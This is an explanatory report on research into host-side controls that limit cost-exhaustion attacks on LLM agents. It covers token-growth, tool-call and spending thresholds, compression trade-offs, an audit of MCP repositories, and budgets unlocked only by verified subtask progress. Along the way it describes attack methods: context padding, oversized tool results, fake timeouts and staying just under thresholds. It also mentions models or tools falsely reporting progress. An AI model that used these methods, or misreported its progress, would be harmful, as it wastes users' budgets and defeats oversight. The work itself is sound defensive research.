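Zhang, Xia and colleagues, who measured the cost of attacks through compromised services, also built controls against these attacks. The host applies the controls before it returns a tool result to the model. The controls measure the run's resource use rather than whether a call repeats, and the researchers defined three presets for them.

| Control | What it limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
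|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | Input tokens in a session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| | Input tokens in one turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth | Tokens added since the previous call | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Tool calls | Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| | Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| | Tool calls in a session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending | Cost of a session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

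The growth control also compares each increase with the size of the first prompt. If pₜ is the number of input tokens in call t and Δₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁, the control stops the run when

Δₜ > τ, or when Δₜ / p₁ > θ and Δₜ > 2,000

Here τ is the limit in the table and θ is 2, 3 or 10, depending on the preset. If the first prompt has 1,500 tokens and a tool result adds 5,000, the moderate preset stops the run. The increase is below the moderate limit of 10,000 tokens, but it is 3.3 times the size of the first prompt.

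The controls cover different kinds of loop. In the Bisheng example, the context grows too slowly to trigger the growth control, but the moderate limit on consecutive tool turns would stop the loop after five turns. Other attacks lead the model to write long, expensive answers, which the spending control catches because it includes the price of output.

The spending control blocks the next call but does not interrupt the current one, so it would have had limited effect on the very long single calls in the Gemini 2.5 Pro case.

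### Attacks that cannot adapt

Zhang, Xia and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks through the controls, and each preset stopped all 41. With the moderate preset, the growth control stopped five of the six kinds of attack at the second or third turn. When the researchers removed it, the other controls stopped those five at turns four to six, after the attacks had cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much.

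A perfect score against recorded attacks is weak evidence, as it is with fixed sets of injections, because the attacks cannot adapt. A real attacker might keep every result just below the thresholds. Any limit on the number of calls also stops every sufficiently long recording, whether or not it contains an attack.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues used seven artificial runs to simulate attackers who know the thresholds, and designed most of the runs to stay below the growth threshold. The moderate preset stopped all seven, and none cost more than $0.105, just over the $0.10 limit. An attacker could still use up the budget and keep the user's task from finishing.

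The controls stopped 23 of the 25 live attack sessions before the next model call. A provider's limit on message size stopped the other two before the controls could act.

### Long tasks that look like loops

The controls also have to let ordinary work continue. In 1,050 harmless runs, the moderate growth control fired only twice, both times because the first prompt was very short. These runs had at most eight turns, so they don't show how the control would affect longer runs.

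A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 input tokens, raised no false alarms in the same runs and stopped all six kinds of attack. But on average it acted after 26.1% of an attack's cost had accrued, compared with 5.1% for a slightly adjusted growth control. The growth control therefore mainly offers earlier detection.

The fixed limit on tool turns did much worse on long tasks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested it on 60 harmless runs that each needed 8 or 12 steps, such as reconciling data or debugging a program. The moderate preset interrupted every run at the sixth turn because it allows only five tool turns in a row.

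The researchers then made the limit on consecutive tool turns depend on how fast the context was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 runs, and the controls together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

This success is weak evidence that the rule will work on new tasks, because the researchers designed it using the same 60 runs. The recorded attacks didn't test the rule either, because none depended on the limit on tool turns. The growth control fired first on 40 of them, and the prompt-size control fired first on the remaining one. The limit on tool turns matters most for slow loops, including some of the seven artificial runs, but the researchers tested those runs with the fixed limit. Under the new rule, a loop that adds very little text might continue until it reaches the spending limit.

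The spending limit also stopped 7 of the 60 harmless runs. The researchers therefore tried raising the limit in stages, from $0.10 to $0.13 after seven of ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. A program checked each milestone, so neither the model nor a tool could raise the limit just by reporting progress.

A test on 24 tasks compared this staged schedule with a fixed cap of $0.10, using Mistral Small 4 with the other three controls switched off. The agent completed 22 tasks with the staged schedule and 13 with the fixed cap. The fixed cap interrupted nine tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of the ten milestones.

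The staged schedule also allowed more spending, so the comparison does not show that checking progress helped. The median session under that schedule cost $0.114, so a fixed cap of $0.13 might have worked nearly as well. The order of the runs may have mattered too. Eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed-cap run went first. When it went second, more of its input came from the cache, which made it cheaper. Zhang, Xia and colleagues therefore claim no separate benefit from checking progress.

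### What compression saves and what it costs

Compressing the agent's history can also control costs, by making each call cheaper instead of stopping the run. It works only if the shorter history still contains what the agent needs.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested this on 12 short tasks, such as adding numbers or sorting items. Each task involved three tool results, each containing a fact needed for the answer. They ran the tasks on GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small 4 under three conditions: the host kept earlier results in full, replaced each with a note of its source, or used a fixed program to extract the facts.

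With the full history, each model solved at least 10 of the 12 tasks. With the extracted facts, one solved 10 and the other 11. When the host deleted the earlier results, each solved only two. Keeping everything cost 29% more than extracting the facts on GPT-OSS-120B and 33% more on Mistral Small 4. The difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per session because the sessions were so short. Extracting the facts should save more in long sessions, where the host resends the history many more times.

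However, repeated calls can cancel the saving from summarising older messages. In the DeLoop tests, summaries cut Qwen3-8B's tokens per step by about 20%, but the agent took 23% more steps, partly because it repeated itself more often. Its total tokens per task therefore fell by less than 2%. It also solved fewer tasks, so it used more tokens for each task it solved.

The results varied with the method of compression:

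| How the host handled the history | Runs with a repeated call | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept it in full | 29.0% | 24,300 | 31.7% |
| Summarised older messages | 57.3% | 23,900 | 25.1% |
| Used ACON, a specialised compressor | 46.3% | 20,500 | 29.3% |
| Cut off older messages | 65.3% | 34,800 | 18.0% |

Cutting off old messages gave the worst results on all three measures and used 43% more tokens than keeping everything. ACON used 16% fewer tokens and succeeded slightly less often. Chen, Singh and colleagues compressed the history when it reached only 4,096 tokens, so a host that compresses much longer histories might save more tokens.

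The two studies differ partly because their tasks do. Agents in the tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues had only three tool steps, so they had little opportunity to repeat themselves. Their host also used a fixed program to extract facts, while Qwen3-8B wrote its own summaries. A fixed program can't generate a false goal or be manipulated into keeping an attacker's instruction, but its developer has to know in advance which facts the agent will need, which is easier for an order record than for a web page.

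### How common such controls are

Zhang, Xia and colleagues also collected 3,830 public repositories of servers and related software for the Model Context Protocol, then audited the full code of 95 chosen at random. Only 17 of the 95 (17.9%) had a working safeguard from at least one of the four categories, and none had safeguards from all four. Nine limited repeated steps or calls, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited the amount of text and one limited spending.

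The audit does not show that most agents run without limits, because the repositories mainly contain tool servers, while the controls belong in the host, which determines what goes back to the model. When the maintainers of the protocol's Python kit closed the researchers' report about the problem, they wrote that the host application is responsible for limiting how tool results return to the context. A company may also set limits in its own configuration, which the audit could not cover.

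The search method also made a large difference. An automated search of the few files collected from each repository, followed by human review, found safeguards in only 1.9% of the 3,830 repositories. That search missed 16 of the 17 that the full audit found. Still, a developer who connects an agent to a public tool server evidently can't assume that the server will limit the agent's costs.

### Budgets tied to verified progress

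*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that gives each part of a task its own budget and lets the agent continue only after the host confirms that the previous part is complete.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's agent to cancel one order and change the delivery address of another. Before the agent starts, the host loads a fixed graph of subtasks, which might be to identify the customer, cancel the first order and update the second. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or change their sequence. When the agent finishes the cancellation, the host looks up the order in the shop's database. It marks the subtask as complete only if the order is cancelled there, regardless of what the model or a tool reports.

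At the end of each subtask, the host replaces the conversation with a short record of verified facts, which it builds by fixed rules. Padding that an attacker added during one subtask is therefore gone when the next begins.

The host sets each budget when its subtask begins, based on earlier runs without attacks. Let Ŷ be a high estimate of the tokens such a subtask needs, and q₁ the most that its first model call could use, counting both the input and the longest permitted output. The budget, before rounding up, is

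B = 1.02 × max(Ŷ, q₁)

The agent receives this budget only once. Retrying, restarting or replanning does not renew it, so the series of individually limited attempts described earlier cannot go on indefinitely.

Before each model call, the host reserves the most tokens the call could use, and afterwards it returns the unused ones. Suppose a subtask has 40,000 tokens left, and the next call has 8,000 tokens of input and can produce up to 16,000 tokens of output. The host reserves 24,000. If the call uses only 9,000, the host returns 15,000 to the subtask, which then has 31,000 left. Because the host never starts a call it can't cover, the total can't exceed the overall limit, as long as the token counts and output caps are reliable. The spending control of Zhang, Xia and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, because the last call can exceed the limit.

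A strict budget will sometimes end useful work, so the host keeps 10% of the total tokens in a recovery pool. If a subtask runs out of tokens, stops making progress or suffers a temporary failure, the host can build a fresh context from verified facts and let the agent try again with tokens from the pool. The whole task gets at most three of these retries, and the pool is never refilled, so an attacker can't get unlimited retries by repeatedly causing failures.

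### What the budgets achieved

Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service and similar tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated users and databases. The baseline agent received the same graph of subtasks but none of the new controls. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks when running on Qwen3.8-Flash. The baseline used an average of 179,400 tokens and the bounded agent used 179,800.

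The researchers then added long padding that stayed in the context, returned one oversized tool result, or made tools report false timeouts. The table shows the results for Qwen3.8-Flash with each attack at its highest intensity.

| Attack | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, bounded agent | Reduction | Task success, bounded agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 percentage points below the baseline |
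| Persistent padding | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 43%, against 57% for the baseline |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 48%, against 43% for the baseline |

The reductions differ partly because the attacks added different numbers of tokens. The false errors added only 38,900 tokens to the baseline's normal use, so even a perfect defence could have cut token use by no more than about 18%. The bounded agent prevented about 96% of the extra tokens from oversized results, 65% of those from padding and 30% of those from false errors.

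With padding, the bounded agent used fewer tokens on average because it completed fewer tasks. Dividing average use by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task for the baseline and about 495,000 for the bounded agent. The budget limited how many tokens any one task could waste, but it did not reduce the number used per completed task.

The test of false errors is also a limited test of runaway loops. The researchers injected at most four errors per task, after which the tools worked normally again, so the baseline had a chance to recover. Both agents had the same maximum number of steps. A budget would save more if the errors never stopped and the host had no other limit.

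Results with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were similar. The bounded agent used about 74% fewer tokens with oversized results, 14% fewer with padding and 8% fewer with false errors. It completed fewer tasks than the baseline at the highest intensity of each attack.

The recovery pool greatly affected how many tasks the agent completed. Chen, Lyu and colleagues ran the bounded agent on Qwen3.8-Flash with and without the pool and averaged the results over all attack intensities.

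| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent padding | 58% | 21% | 39% |
| Oversized tool result | 64% | 23% | 19% |
| False errors | 55% | 31% | 32% |

Without recovery, the controls would have caused many tasks to fail when attackers targeted the budget. The agents needed well under half of the pool on average, so a fairly small reserve was enough to save many tasks.

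### Why the host must be able to check the work

The system depends on the host being able to detect when a subtask is complete. Otherwise, the host can't determine whether to unlock the next subtask or whether a recovery attempt has worked. This is easy in the shop example because the database records whether an order has been cancelled. But no database records whether a request such as "improve this codebase" or "find the best explanation for these results" has been fulfilled.

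The fixed graph also requires someone to know the subtasks before the agent starts, as CaMeL's plans do, so the system suits routine services better than open-ended research. The budgets require a history of similar work. Chen, Lyu and colleagues' calibration formula needs at least 19 training tasks, and they fitted it separately for each model and type of task. Calibrating budgets this way is practical for a company that handles thousands of refunds, but not for someone who gives an agent an unusual one-off project.

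A second model could check subtasks that a program can't, but the host would then release tokens based on a model's judgment that the work is done, which the system is meant to avoid.
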